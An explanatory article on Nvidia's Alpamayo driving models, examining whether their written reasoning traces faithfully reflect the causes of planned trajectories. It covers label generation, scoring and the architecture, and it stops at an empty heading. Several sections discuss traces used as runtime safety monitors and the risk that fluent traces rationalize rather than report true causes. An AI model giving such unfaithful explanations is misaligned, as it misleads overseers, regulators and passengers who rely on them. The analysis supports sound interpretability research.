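# Alpamayo's reasoning traces as explanations of self-driving decisions

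## What is Alpamayo, and what does Nvidia say its explanations are for?

Alpamayo is a family of AI models for self-driving cars from Nvidia, the American company best known for its AI chips. An Alpamayo model takes in video from a car's cameras, plans a path for the next few seconds, and produces a short English text giving a reason for the manoeuvre. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, introduced the family on 5 January 2026 at CES, the yearly electronics show in Las Vegas. In a press release that day, Nvidia (2026) quoted Huang as saying that Alpamayo allows vehicles to "drive safely in complex environments and explain their driving decisions".

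Nvidia's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026), a short page for developers, gives an example from Alpamayo 1.5, the second version: "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones encroaching into the ..." This sentence is a reasoning trace, or trace for short, which is text that a model writes before or alongside its output, presented as the reasons for that output. The model also produces a trajectory, a list of 64 points that mark where the car should be at each tenth of a second for the next 6.4 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, those points cover about 89 metres of road, and a reader of the trace would expect them to shift left near the cones. Nobody can tell from the trace alone whether the cones actually affected the path.

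### How such a model drives

Older self-driving software splits the work into stages. One program finds the vehicles, people and lane markings around the car, another predicts how they will move, and another plans a path, with hand-made interfaces between them. An end-to-end model replaces these stages with neural networks trained together to turn raw sensor data directly into vehicle motion. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the research paper in which Nvidia first described the system, says the industry has moved in this direction because training can then improve the whole system at once. But engineers lose the intermediate results, such as the list of objects the software had found, that used to help them work out what went wrong.

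Most end-to-end models learn by imitating recorded human driving, so they do best in situations with many recordings. They do worse in the "long tail", the many different situations that are each rare, such as construction zones, half-hidden pedestrians and odd right-of-way disputes. Nvidia's researchers call end-to-end performance there "brittle", which they attribute to the scarcity of examples and the models' limited understanding of cause and effect.

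Huang said in his keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), that a rare scene usually breaks down into ordinary parts. A lorry unloading beside a school crossing in the rain may be new to the model, but a stopped vehicle, a crossing and a wet road are not. The car "just needs to reason about it", he said. In this pitch, the reasoning is meant to improve the driving, whether or not anyone reads it.

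The method comes from language models. A chain of thought is a trace that a model writes step by step before it gives its answer, and systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the practice common because the extra writing often improves the answer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces both text and physical actions. Alpamayo is a VLA with a chain of thought. A large vision-language model processes the video and writes the trace, and a smaller component, the action expert, turns the larger model's internal state into a smooth trajectory. In *Alpamayo-R1* the whole task is one sequence:

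[camera images, ego-motion history, Reason, τ]

In this field, "ego" means the car that the model drives. The model generates each item based on everything before it. The last item, τ, is the trajectory, which consists of 64 triples (xᵢ, yᵢ, θᵢ) of position and heading. Because the reason comes before τ, the text can in principle affect the path, but experiments are needed to measure how much it does.

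Nvidia calls its format for reasoning traces Chain of Causation. Each trace names one driving decision and the observed factors that caused it. The model learns this format from labels that people and other AI models wrote.

### How Nvidia scores the driving and the text

The usual score for a planned path is average displacement error (ADE). It compares the model's 64 points with the 64 points that the human driver actually passed through:

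ADE = (1/64) × Σ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖, summed over i = 1 to 64

Here p̂ᵢ is the planned position at step i and pᵢ is the recorded one. A plan that stays one metre to the left of the human path throughout scores 1.0 metre. Nvidia reports a variant, minADE₆, in which the model samples six trajectories and only the one closest to the human path counts. This allows for scenes with more than one sensible course, since a driver might pass the cones or wait behind them. It also means that five poor plans do not worsen the score if the sixth is good.

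ADE is measured in open-loop tests, where the recording plays on regardless of what the model plans. In its August 2026 technical blog on Alpamayo 2 Super, Nvidia gives the example of a lane change in which the car in the next lane continues along its recorded path, though a real driver would brake or sound the horn. Closed-loop simulation fixes this problem. Nvidia's simulator, AlpaSim, renders what the cameras would see, gets a plan from the model, moves the simulated car accordingly and renders the scene again. Small errors can then build up until the car crashes or leaves the road, which no open-loop score would reveal.

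Nvidia changed its test sets between releases, so the published figures can't all be compared directly. On 937 difficult recorded samples, the model card for version 1, Nvidia's *Alpamayo 1*, gives a minADE₆ of 1.22 metres, and Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) gives 1.11 metres for version 1.5. On a later set of 1,434 samples, version 1.5 scores 0.916 metres and the much larger 2 Super scores 0.911. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact page about the family, lists 1.22, 0.916 and 0.911 in one row, which makes the improvement from version 1 to 1.5 look nearly three times as large as it was on a common set. The simulation scores have the same problem, with version 1.5 scoring 0.81 on its model card and 1.37 (± 0.10) in the August blog. The blog gives 2 Super a score of 1.50 (± 0.13), and its margin overlaps with the one for version 1.5.

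All of these numbers measure the driving. Nvidia evaluates the text with separate benchmarks that compare a model's words with reference answers. On Nvidia's own benchmark of unusual scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 scores 0.414 and Alpamayo 2 Super scores 0.433, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scores 0.502. A high score means that the text resembles a good explanation of the scene, and a model can evidently get one without driving the car.

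### The releases

*Alpamayo-R1* appeared in October 2025, with a promise to release the models later. The paper reported up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version trained to output only trajectories. Nvidia posted the weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run the model) on 3 December and renamed the model Alpamayo 1 at CES a month later. Three more releases followed in 2026.

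| Model | Weights or announcement | Parameters | Outputs | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 3 December 2025; launch on 5 January 2026 | 10 billion | Trajectory and trace | Non-commercial at first, now OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19 March 2026 | 10 billion | Trajectory, trace, answers to questions | For research and development at first, now OpenMDW-1.1 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 4 August 2026 | 34 billion | Trajectory, trace, meta-action, answers tied to image regions, automatic labels | OpenMDW-1.1 |
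| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 10 November 2026 | 2 billion | Trajectory, trace when needed, answers to questions | Weights on Hugging Face |

Version 1.5 accepts questions and spoken-style directions such as "turn left in 200m", according to Nvidia's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026). It is also the first release that Nvidia trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives a score. The meta-actions introduced with 2 Super are one- or two-word summaries of intent ("yield", "stop", "change lanes"). 2 Super was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million traces, according to its model card, Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). The first version had 80,000 hours and 700,000 traces.

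OpenMDW-1.1 is a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation that covers commercial use, modification and resale. In its August announcement, Nvidia extended the licence to the whole family, so a carmaker can now use a model derived from any Alpamayo model in a product without asking Nvidia's permission. The press release describes Alpamayo models as "teachers" from which developers train smaller models for the vehicle. Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces 2 Edge, the Alpamayo model built to run on a car's own computer.

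### How firmly each document puts the claim

Nvidia has described the traces in a keynote, a press release, a research paper, several blogs and a set of model cards, and the wording gets more modest roughly in that order.

Huang made his strongest claim on stage, where he told the audience that Alpamayo gives "the reasons by which it came about that action", and does so "in every single scenario". Taken literally, this means the reasons describe how the decision arose. The written statement uses the looser verb "explain". News reports sometimes merged the two, though Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) kept them separate. Fortune (2026) also noticed that the "ChatGPT moment" for machines in the physical world was "here" in the press release but only "nearly here" in the keynote. Fortune credited both versions to Huang, but in Rev's transcript the narrator of a promotional video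 says "nearly here".

In the body of the press release, Nvidia says Alpamayo 1 produces traces "showing the logic behind each decision". Its launch post for developers says such traces "expose" that logic and "mirror human thought processes". The legal notice at the end of the press release lists Huang's sentence, including the part about explaining driving decisions, among the forward-looking statements, for which results may differ materially from expectations. Such notices are routine, so the listing has little significance, but it does treat explaining decisions as something expected of the product.

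The research paper sets a design goal for the traces. They "should explicitly link observed scene evidence to concrete driving decisions", and those decisions should in turn condition or control the trajectory. The paper then describes the training meant to reach this goal. By August 2026, Nvidia was writing in its technical blog that a trace "provides insights into why a driving decision was made". The model cards for versions 1 and 1.5 are plainer and call the traces text "describing driving decisions and causal factors", a description that would also fit a good caption.

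The paper uses reinforcement learning to make the reason and the path agree, but Nvidia's code notes state that the Alpamayo 1 release "has not undergone RL post-training". The model that Huang launched as one that explains its decisions had therefore skipped the training meant to tie explanation to action. Version 1.5 did go through that training, and its model card cites a 37% gain in reasoning-action consistency, meaning agreement between the manoeuvre a trace describes and the trajectory planned with it. But a leftover editing note beside the figure says to update it once a 10-billion-parameter model exists, so the figure evidently comes from the paper's models, not version 1.5. The cards for all three larger models also carry a general caution that developers must do additional testing before deployment.

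The 2 Edge model generates a trace "only when needed", to save computing time in routine driving. An engineer who wants to know why a car running the model did something on an uneventful stretch of road may find no trace.

### Validation

Nvidia makes its broadest claims about validation, the work of showing that a system drives safely enough for its intended use. In *LLM Info*, the company says the trace makes decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". An Nvidia promotional page for manufacturers goes further and offers "clear, auditable logic traces" for every vehicle decision, with regulators' demands in mind. The August announcement connects the traces to ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and to Halos, Nvidia's safety system. According to Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Halos pairs Alpamayo with independent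 checks.

*Alpamayo-R1* also raises a use for the traces during the drive, rather than in an audit afterwards: "the potential for runtime safety cross-checks and monitoring". A monitor would compare the trace with the trajectory, or with what the sensors show, before the car acts on the plan. If the trace describes a stop for a pedestrian but the trajectory's 64 points show the car speeding up through the crossing, the monitor could reject the plan. Meta-actions make such a check easier to program, because software can compare the label "stop" with a list of positions far more easily than it can interpret a sentence. The technical blog proposes having an evaluator compare meta-actions with the trajectory in this way.

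Nvidia also proposes using Alpamayo to evaluate other models. It mentions "reasoning-based evaluators" in the press release and explains in later posts that a large Alpamayo model generates a reference trajectory and a reference reason for a scene, which developers use to grade a smaller model's output. In November 2026 Nvidia added AlpaJudge, a model that grades reasoning traces. One variant compares a trace with a reference, and another works without one. Nvidia calibrated AlpaJudge against human ratings and uses its scores to select training examples and as rewards in reinforcement learning.

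Huang's own case for safety did not rely on any of this. He said of the Alpamayo software that "nobody knows until you drive it forever" whether it is perfectly safe. His remedy was a second, conventional set of driving software, which he called "fully traceable." It runs in parallel in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and an evaluator hands control to it when confidence in Alpamayo is low.

The validation claims hold only if the factors named in a trace are the ones that shaped the trajectory. Researchers call such a trace faithful. A mismatch between the trace, the scene and the plan must also reliably indicate danger.

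### Debugging

When a test car brakes for no visible reason, its developers need to know which part of the system to fix. Nvidia's researchers list "better interpretability via human-readable decision rationales" among the advantages of reasoning in text. Nvidia is more definite in the August blog, where it writes that developers can view the trace and the trajectory side by side to "diagnose whether a failure originated in perception, reasoning, or action generation".

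In the cone example, if the car clips a cone and the trace has no mention of cones, the model presumably failed to detect them. If the cones are in the trace but its conclusion is that the lane is clear, the fault would be in the reasoning. If the trace contains a decision to nudge left but the points continue straight ahead, the fault would be in the action expert. These inferences all treat the text as a substitute for the intermediate results that end-to-end training removed.

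Engineers can also ask the newer models questions. Nvidia's *Which platforms give AV engineers the ability to probe their model* (2026) recommends text-based questions about driving decisions for "transparency and safety auditing during development". 2 Super can accompany its answers with boxes on the camera images, showing reviewers which van or cyclist the text refers to. Nvidia reports that the overlap between the model's boxes and the correct ones was 0.71 on an internal test, where 1 is a perfect match. Qwen3-VL 32B, a general vision-language model from Alibaba, scored 0.17.

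Automatic labelling is part of the same daily work. A development team may want to find every clip in a huge store of driving video in which a car yielded to an ambulance, with the reason attached. Labelling such clips by hand is slow and expensive. Nvidia says that using 2 Super as a labeller can cut the job "from months to days". On 8,000 clips, an internal judge model scored the similarity of its labels to those of human experts at 0.652, against 0.450 for Qwen3-VL. (The blog prints the same two numbers for question answering, so one pair may be a copying slip.) By default the labeller is given the path that the car went on to take, so it explains a manoeuvre after the fact, which is a different task from giving a reason beforehand.

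The diagnoses can be right only if a fault in seeing, deciding or steering shows up in the matching part of the trace or trajectory. To be useful, the labels must match the causes that a careful human observer would identify.

### Trust

Nvidia's documents discuss trust in relation to several groups of people. The press release calls explainability "critical to scaling trust and safety in intelligent vehicles", without specifying whose trust. The August announcement refers to developers, who are meant to be able to "inspect, validate and trust" the system's choices. Another Nvidia promotional page says that natural-language explanations build trust in autonomous vehicle systems generally. *LLM Info* includes passengers by listing "in-cabin explainability" as a use, in which the car speaks its reasons aloud and answers questions from the back seat.

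Passengers heard no such explanations in the launch demonstration. Huang introduced a video of a hands-free drive, which Nvidia (2026) says took place in busy San Francisco traffic. The only words from the video in Rev's transcript are a route notice, a reminder to buckle up and "You have arrived".

The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* interprets Nvidia's appeal to trust as partly a strategy for dealing with regulators. It argues that courts and officials will want to know why a car swerved, and that a car is easier to certify and defend if it can output a reason for swerving. That is a plausible forecast of how officials will behave. It also makes the accuracy of the explanations more important, because a fluent justification would help the manufacturer in the same way whether or not it gave the real cause.

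The trust claim holds only if the traces help people rely on the car when its plan is sound and doubt it when the plan is bad. The reasons given for bad plans must therefore be less convincing than those given for sound ones.

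## Where does Alpamayo learn the reasons it writes?

Alpamayo learned to write reasons by imitating examples. To build the Chain of Causation dataset, Nvidia collected 700,000 short segments of recorded driving and labelled each with a brief text giving the reason for the manoeuvre. It then trained the first version of Alpamayo to reproduce both the label and the driver's path. Later versions learned from more labels, and Nvidia reports 3 million for Alpamayo 1.5.

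### Faults in earlier datasets

Nvidia designed its labels to avoid three faults that *Alpamayo-R1* describes in earlier datasets of driving explanations. One is that they describe the driver's behaviour vaguely. For example, a published label for a scene where a person pushes a trolley towards the car ends with "Please be cautious." The driver could do that by slowing down or steering around the person, so a model learns little from the label about which path to plan.

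Superficial reasons are another fault. A label for a highway scene mentions that the weather is sunny, there is no traffic light and no pedestrians appear to be present. These details may be true, but they don't explain what the driver did.

Nvidia also found that labellers often saw the whole clip and explained the driver's decision by events that came after it. Suppose a driver slows for a bend, and a child runs into the road three seconds later. A labeller who has watched to the end may write that the car slowed for the child. During training, the model receives only the video up to the decision, so this label would teach it to write about a child who is not in its input. Nvidia's researchers call this problem "causal confusion".

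### What a label contains

To prevent vagueness, every label must centre on a driving decision from a fixed list of 15. Seven concern speed, such as following the car ahead, yielding, or stopping at a line or red light, and eight concern steering, such as keeping to the lane, turning or changing lanes. A labeller chooses at most one of each kind. The definitions separate manoeuvres that look alike on video. For example, slowing behind a car in the same stream of traffic is "lead obstacle following", while slowing to let a crossing car go first is "yield".

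The causes come from a list of what Nvidia calls critical components. It covers other road users, traffic lights, signs, road shape, lane markings, the planned route and special conditions such as construction or bad weather. Labellers can add to the list, but they may record a component only if it directly influenced the decision. For example, they would record heavy rain that made the driver slow down, but not sunshine on an empty highway.

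Each training sample contains two seconds of video before a moment called the keyframe and about six seconds after it. To keep out future causes, Nvidia requires all the causes to come from the first two seconds. When the car reacts to something, such as an obstacle in its lane, the keyframe is usually 0.5 seconds before the reaction begins, when the driver should have seen the cause but not yet acted on it. For red lights, the keyframe is either half a second before braking or the frame in which the light turns yellow or red, whichever is later, because a driver may already be slowing when the light changes. If the driver is preparing for a manoeuvre, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes, Nvidia takes keyframes from anywhere in the waiting period.

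Nvidia labels only moments when it expects a clear link between a cause and a decision, and it developed the trace format for such eventful moments. The first Alpamayo model, however, writes a trace in this format for every input, so it has to produce a reason even when nothing much is happening on the road.

### One clip from video to label

*Alpamayo-R1* includes the finished label for a clip in which the car reaches an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop and take turns. According to the label, the car is slowing and waiting at the stop sign, a black SUV from the left and a white car from the right are going straight, and the car will probably proceed after yielding to both. Nvidia does not show the intermediate work for this clip, but the rules for human labelling determine most of it.

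A program first selects the clip because it contains a stop for a traffic sign. The keyframe is half a second before the car starts to brake. In the first stage of labelling, the annotator uses only the two seconds before the keyframe and records what might matter: the stop sign, the all-way layout, the SUV and the white car.

In the second stage, the annotator also watches the six seconds that follow. The labelling tool adds graphs of speed and steering and an overhead view with the lanes and obstacles marked. The annotator first discards the sample if the driving was illegal or unsafe, such as rolling through the stop sign. Otherwise, the annotator picks the first decision after the keyframe, here "stop for static constraints" for speed and probably "lane keeping" for steering. The annotator then writes the label, using only causes from the first stage and any relevant route instruction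 or traffic rule.

A different annotator then checks the result, and experienced auditors recheck 10% to 20% of all labels. The checkers reject circular reasons and require each decision to have at least one recorded cause or be marked as having an unobserved cause. They also prefer the most immediate cause. If a van had been standing between the car and the stop sign, the label should have named the van, not the sign.

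The printed label suggests that the time limit is hard to enforce. An annotator could probably see the SUV and the white car half a second before the braking, but might not know that both would go straight. That is much easier to tell from the next six seconds. The annotator may have inferred it from how the cars were moving, or the keyframe may have come later than the rule implies.

Because bad driving is discarded, the human-written labels contain good reasons for acceptable manoeuvres, but no examples where the true reason is that the driver failed to notice something. A model that imitates these labels has little chance to learn how to explain a bad plan.

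### How GPT-5 writes most of the labels

People wrote or verified only a small part of the dataset. *CASCADE*, a later Nvidia paper (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026), describes the dataset as labelled by GPT-5, with a human-labelled part of about 10% that Nvidia has not published. Alpamayo therefore learned most of its reasons from GPT-5.

In automatic labelling, a program first classifies the car's motion ten times a second into simple categories such as "maintain speed", "gentle decelerate" and "steer left". A change of category marks a keyframe. In the stop-sign clip, this would be the frame where "maintain speed" changes to "gentle decelerate".

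GPT-5 then receives the video at two frames per second, together with the car's trajectory, its speed and the motion categories. The prompt directs it to find the critical components in the first two seconds and to use the later video and the trajectory to identify the decision. GPT-5 ranks the possible causes and keeps only those that directly influenced the decision.

Nvidia has a good reason to give labellers the driver's future path. Many scenes allow more than one sensible manoeuvre, and a "yield" label is useless for training if the driver went first. But a labeller that knows what the driver did can come up with reasons to fit it. Human annotators have a tool that separates past from future, while the only safeguard Nvidia describes for GPT-5 is an instruction.

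In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how showing a model the car's future path affects its explanations. They had the same large model, Qwen3.5-397B, explain each of 100 scenes with hard braking, stops or sharp turns twice. The two prompts were identical except that one included ten points showing where the car went over the next five seconds. Two annotators scored the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them.

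Annotators counted an invented object, event or traffic control as a severe hallucination if it mattered to the decision. They recorded one in 29% of ratings when the path was hidden from the model and in 50% when it was included. In one case, the model justified a turn with a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. When the annotators compared the two explanations for each scene, they preferred the one written without the path in 121 of 200 judgments and the other in 48, with 31 ties. Neither prompt asked the model to justify a known outcome, so merely having the path in the input seems to have been enough to distort the explanations.

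These rates do not carry over directly to Nvidia's dataset. GPT-5 is a different model, the scenes were unusually hard, and Nvidia's prompt separates the search for causes from the choice of decision. The scores also miss a drawback of hiding the path. The annotators did not know what the driver had done, so an explanation could score well while recommending a different manoeuvre. Still, the experiment changed only whether the prompt included the path, and Nvidia's pipeline does include it.

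Schmalfuss and colleagues make a broader criticism, calling large-scale reasoning labels "frequently scene-contradicting". They cite *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) as evidence, but that study examined what a trained driving model wrote rather than the labels it had learned from. It is at most indirect evidence that the labels are wrong.

### What Nvidia's evaluation measured

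Nvidia tested the labels on 2,000 samples covering its main types of scene. GPT-5 also did the grading. Because language models can make things up when they grade free text, Nvidia split the task into true/false questions about the driving decision, the presence of causes, and whether the link between them is valid. For the stop-sign clip, the questions might be whether the car stopped for a fixed control point, whether the label includes the sign, and whether the sign is a valid reason for stopping.

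People graded the same automatic labels, and their judgments matched GPT-5's 92% of the time. This figure measures how often GPT-5 agreed with people, not the share of labels that were correct. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 grades well if most of the answers were "true", because two graders who each answered "true" at random to nine questions in ten would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

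Using this grader, Nvidia found that structured labels had a causal score 132.8% higher than free-form ones, or about 2.33 times as high. Since the score cannot exceed 100%, the free-form labels must have scored below 43%, which is poor by this standard. The ratio doesn't show how well the structured labels scored, because a rise from 30% to 70% would produce it, and so would a rise from 40% to 93%. The comparison also somewhat favours the structured format, because the questions ask for an explicit decision and explicit causes, which free-form labels do not have to include.

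Another weakness is that GPT-5 both writes labels and does the grading. If it mistakes a parked car for a moving one when writing a label, it may repeat the mistake when grading. Human checks help, but *nuReasoning* (2026), a paper on a dataset of rare driving situations with human-corrected labels, warns that they cannot remove all of the labelling model's systematic biases. It also warns that its own agreement figures should not be read as the accuracy of the final labels.

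Nvidia's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026), a public contest, also ranks entrants by how closely their explanations of driving clips resemble a label. Entrants don't submit a trajectory. In October 2026, Nvidia removed 15 clips from the main test because human annotations of the causes in them had become available through CASCADE.

### Explaining the driver and explaining the model

A Chain of Causation label is an outside observer's account of why a recorded driver acted. The driver gives no reason at any point in the labeling procedure. The driver at the all-way stop may have braked because of the sign, out of habit at a familiar junction, or because a passenger said something. These cases would look much the same on video, and the observer would label the sign as the cause in each.

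Researchers recognised this problem well before Alpamayo. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced BDD-X in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). It is a set of 6,984 dashboard videos with human-written explanations of over 26,000 actions. They asked online workers to imagine they were driving instructors and to write what the driver did and why in separate boxes. Researchers still use BDD-X, for example in *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of driving explanations.

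Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their explanations were "often rationalizations (generated by an observer rather than the driver)". They added that nobody could obtain the true reasons of the neural network that controlled the car. To bring the text closer to those reasons, they trained the explanation network to attend to the same parts of the image as the driving network. They reported that this generally improved the explanations, meaning that the text more closely matched what the human observers had written.

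Better annotation does not remove the difficulty. For CASCADE, Nvidia's annotators and reviewers spent roughly 1,500 hours on 2,066 clips, linking each important action to its causes. They still could not identify a cause in 335 cases, 98 of which involved the recording car's own actions. Schmalfuss and colleagues describe the remaining links as expert judgments about causes, which no one has verified by intervention. Verifying the cause at the all-way stop would mean rerunning the scene without the sign to see whether the driver still braked, which is impossible with a recording.

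A model trained on such labels is one step further removed. In the supervised stage of training, Nvidia adjusts the model so that it assigns a higher probability to the label and the recorded driving together. By the rules of probability, the quantity that training increases has two parts:

log π(Reason, a | o) = log π(Reason | o) + log π(a | o, Reason)

Here o is the model's input (camera images and the car's past motion), Reason is the label, a is the driver's sequence of accelerations and changes of direction, and π is the probability the model assigns. The term log π(Reason | o) increases when the model becomes more likely to write what the labeller wrote. The term log π(a | o, Reason) increases when the model, given that text, becomes more likely to drive as the driver did. Neither term compares the text with the computation that produced the path.

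Although the path is conditioned on the text, the images may already contain all the information the model needs to plan it. The model could plan a stop because of the white line on the road, and write "stop sign" because labels for such scenes usually contain those words. Training would reward both the path and the text.

For the all-way stop, the trained model wrote that the car was stopping for the sign and oncoming traffic, and that it had to yield because of a black SUV and a white pickup truck. Nvidia presents this trace as correct, and it is close to the human label. It correctly describes the scene and the traffic rule, but to find out whether the SUV affected the planned path, researchers would have to remove it from the images and see whether the path changed. They can run this test on a model, but not on the original driver.

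Alpamayo 2 Super can also label its own plans. When a clip has no recorded future path, Nvidia's sample code makes the model plan one and then label it as the "observed" motion. The model therefore writes a trace before planning and a label afterwards. A developer could compare the two, but agreement would prove little, since the same model writes both and was trained to write them in the same way.

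Nvidia answers such doubts by saying that its labels do more than describe, because each one ties causes to a specific decision, and the decision to a path, so that reasoning becomes "a functional component" of driving. The researchers cite the model's better planning as support. Better planning is good evidence that the labels are useful for training, but weaker evidence that they name the right causes, because a label can have the cause wrong and still help the model plan the right manoeuvre. For example, if the driver stopped for a pedestrian but the label mentions only a stop sign, the label still teaches the model to stop.

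The researchers also admit that the automatic labels are imperfect. They argue that a perfect causal score is unnecessary and may not be a well-defined target, because causes in complex traffic are ambiguous and the human labels are noisy. They value automatic labels mainly because they make large-scale training possible. They warn that a model trained only by imitation may pick up quirks of the labels, name causes that are not in the scene, or write a reason that contradicts its own path. They use reinforcement learning to address these problems, but the reward for good reasoning again comes from comparing the model's trace with a label.

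## How does a written reason reach the steering and the brakes?

The words of a trace do not control the car directly. The action expert plans from the language model's internal state and produces a list of accelerations and curvatures. A formula turns this list into a path, which the car's controller follows by steering and braking. The construction cones in Nvidia's example can illustrate these steps.

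### From the cameras to a sentence

By default, Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 receive images from four cameras: a wide-angle and a telephoto camera facing forward, and one angled to each side. Each camera supplies four frames, a tenth of a second apart. The model also receives 16 positions and headings from the car's last 1.6 seconds, and a short prompt that asks for reasoning followed by a trajectory.

A language model works on tokens, which are small pieces of text or image that the software represents as lists of numbers. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a vision encoder converts a picture of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens. Nvidia added a vocabulary of tokens for the motion history.

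The labellers could take causes from two seconds of video, but Nvidia's model card for version 1.5 lists an input window of only 0.4 seconds. If a cyclist disappeared behind a parked van one second before the keyframe, the label may mention the cyclist even though none of the model's input frames show them. Training on such labels could teach the model to mention cyclists based on other evidence, such as the type of street.

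The language model is Cosmos-Reason, which Nvidia built for robots and vehicles and trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. Alpamayo 1.5 has 8.2 billion parameters in Cosmos-Reason and another 2.3 billion in the action expert. Cosmos-Reason processes all the input tokens together and then writes the trace one token at a time. In the cone scene, it writes that the car should nudge to the left for more clearance. It draws each token from a probability distribution, so a second run on the same images could produce a different sentence.

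The language model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. At each of its 36 layers, it keeps two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how strongly later computations draw on that token, and the value is the information they take from it. Engineers call this store the KV cache. By the end of the trace, the cache has entries for the images, the prompt, the motion history and the trace itself.

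In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) went through the 3,462 lines of code that Nvidia released for running the model. They found no separate interface between reasoning and planning, because the action expert takes the KV cache directly as its input. The program converts the trace's tokens into readable English only after the action expert has finished. The planner therefore uses the internal states that accompanied the trace, not the English sentence that a person reads.

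### From internal states to a path

The action expert plans by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a sensible output through a series of small corrections. It starts with 64 random pairs of numbers. Each pair stands for an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the path bends. The network reads the current pairs together with the cache and predicts the direction in which each number should move. The program moves the numbers a tenth of the way and repeats this ten times:

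new A = A + 0.1 × F(A, o, Reason)

Here A is the list of 64 pairs, o is the camera and motion input, Reason is the trace, and F is the direction that the action expert predicts.

To train the expert, Nvidia takes the controls D that reproduce a recorded driver's path and mixes them with random noise ε, giving t × D + (1 − t) × ε for some t between 0 and 1. The expert learns to predict D − ε, the direction from the noise to the driver's controls. Suppose the driver was braking, with an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared, and the random starting value is +1. The correct direction is −3, so each of ten steps adds −0.3 and the final value is −2. On the road there is no recorded answer, so the expert estimates the direction from the cache. Different random starts can lead to different plans.

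A standard rule called the unicycle model then converts the controls into positions. It treats the car as a point that moves in the direction it is facing:

vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + ΔT aᵢ

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + ΔT κᵢ vᵢ + ½ ΔT² κᵢ aᵢ

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + ½ ΔT (vᵢ cos θᵢ + vᵢ₊₁ cos θᵢ₊₁)

The rule for y is the same as for x, with sines in place of cosines. In these equations v is speed, θ is heading, a is acceleration, κ is curvature and ΔT is 0.1 seconds. In one step, a car that is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 2 metres per second squared on a curve with a radius of 100 metres moves about 1.4 metres, turns by 0.8 degrees and slows from 13.9 to 13.7 metres per second. Sixty-four such steps give the trajectory.

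Nvidia first tried training the model directly on positions, but noise in the recorded positions disturbed the training. Using controls also rules out paths that no car could follow, such as a sudden jump sideways.

### How information can bypass the words

The action expert takes both o and Reason as inputs, so it can learn to plan from the images without using the trace. In the cone scene, the cache entries for the front camera may contain the position of the cones and the width of the free lane. The expert could plan the same shift to the left from those entries even if the trace mentioned a parked van instead of the cones.

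The trace's entries can also contain information from the images, because the language model computes each word's entry from that word and everything before it, including the images. The entry for "cones" can therefore include how far away the cones are, which the sentence leaves out. So even if researchers showed that the expert relies heavily on the trace's entries, that would not show that it relies on what the words mean.

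In a hypothetical car whose separate planner received only the sentence and the current speed, the cones could affect the path only through the text. If someone changed "left" to "right", the planner would have to steer right. But the car would drive badly, because the sentence doesn't specify how far away the cones are or how far they stick out into the lane. A text with enough measurements to plan 64 points would be long and slow to write, so Nvidia has a good engineering reason to give the action expert the images.

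Even in the text-only car, the text could control the driving and still give the wrong cause. The planner needs the words "nudge to the left" but can work without the words about the cones. The language model might have produced the nudge instruction because of an oncoming lorry and written "cones" because cones usually appear in such sentences.

Alpamayo 2 Super allows something closer to this arrangement. According to Nvidia's fact page, developers can pass the model's meta-actions to a conventional planner, which receives "yield", for example, and works out the path itself. The planner then acts on the label, but the written cause has no definite role in the driving.

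The order of training also favours the direct route from images to path. Nvidia taught the model to plan before teaching it to write reasons, so it could already drive without a trace. *Alpamayo-R1* compares two half-billion-parameter models that Nvidia trained further on the same kind of clips, one with traces and one with trajectories alone. On ordinary test clips, without route directions, the model with traces had a minADE₆ of 0.955 metres and the model without them had 0.971, a difference of 1.6 centimetres. On difficult clips, with route directions, the difference was 12.6 centimetres, which is the source of Nvidia's 12% figure.

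So images and motion history supply nearly everything the model needs for ordinary clips. The larger gap on difficult clips suggests that traces help there. But the comparison can't separate the benefit of having the text during the drive from the benefit of having trained on it, since learning to name causes may improve how the model processes images.

Two groups trying to make Alpamayo faster found further hints about how its traces affect its driving. When the model samples six trajectories, it normally writes a separate trace for each. Jeon and colleagues made all the trajectories share one trace, and they remained about as varied as before. If the wording strongly steered the path, sharing a trace should have made the paths more alike. This is weak evidence, though, because the six traces for a scene may be nearly the same to begin with.

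Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, saved time by reusing cache entries from earlier video frames, which made the entries slightly inaccurate. The error of a single planned path grew by about 0.3 metres, while the language output was much less affected. They attribute this to the writing drawing mainly on recent tokens, whereas the action expert draws on the whole cache. Disturbing the image entries can therefore change the driving while leaving the stated reason largely the same. Neither group ran the more direct test of changing a trace's content to see whether the path changed too.

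### Two decoders and a one-way connection

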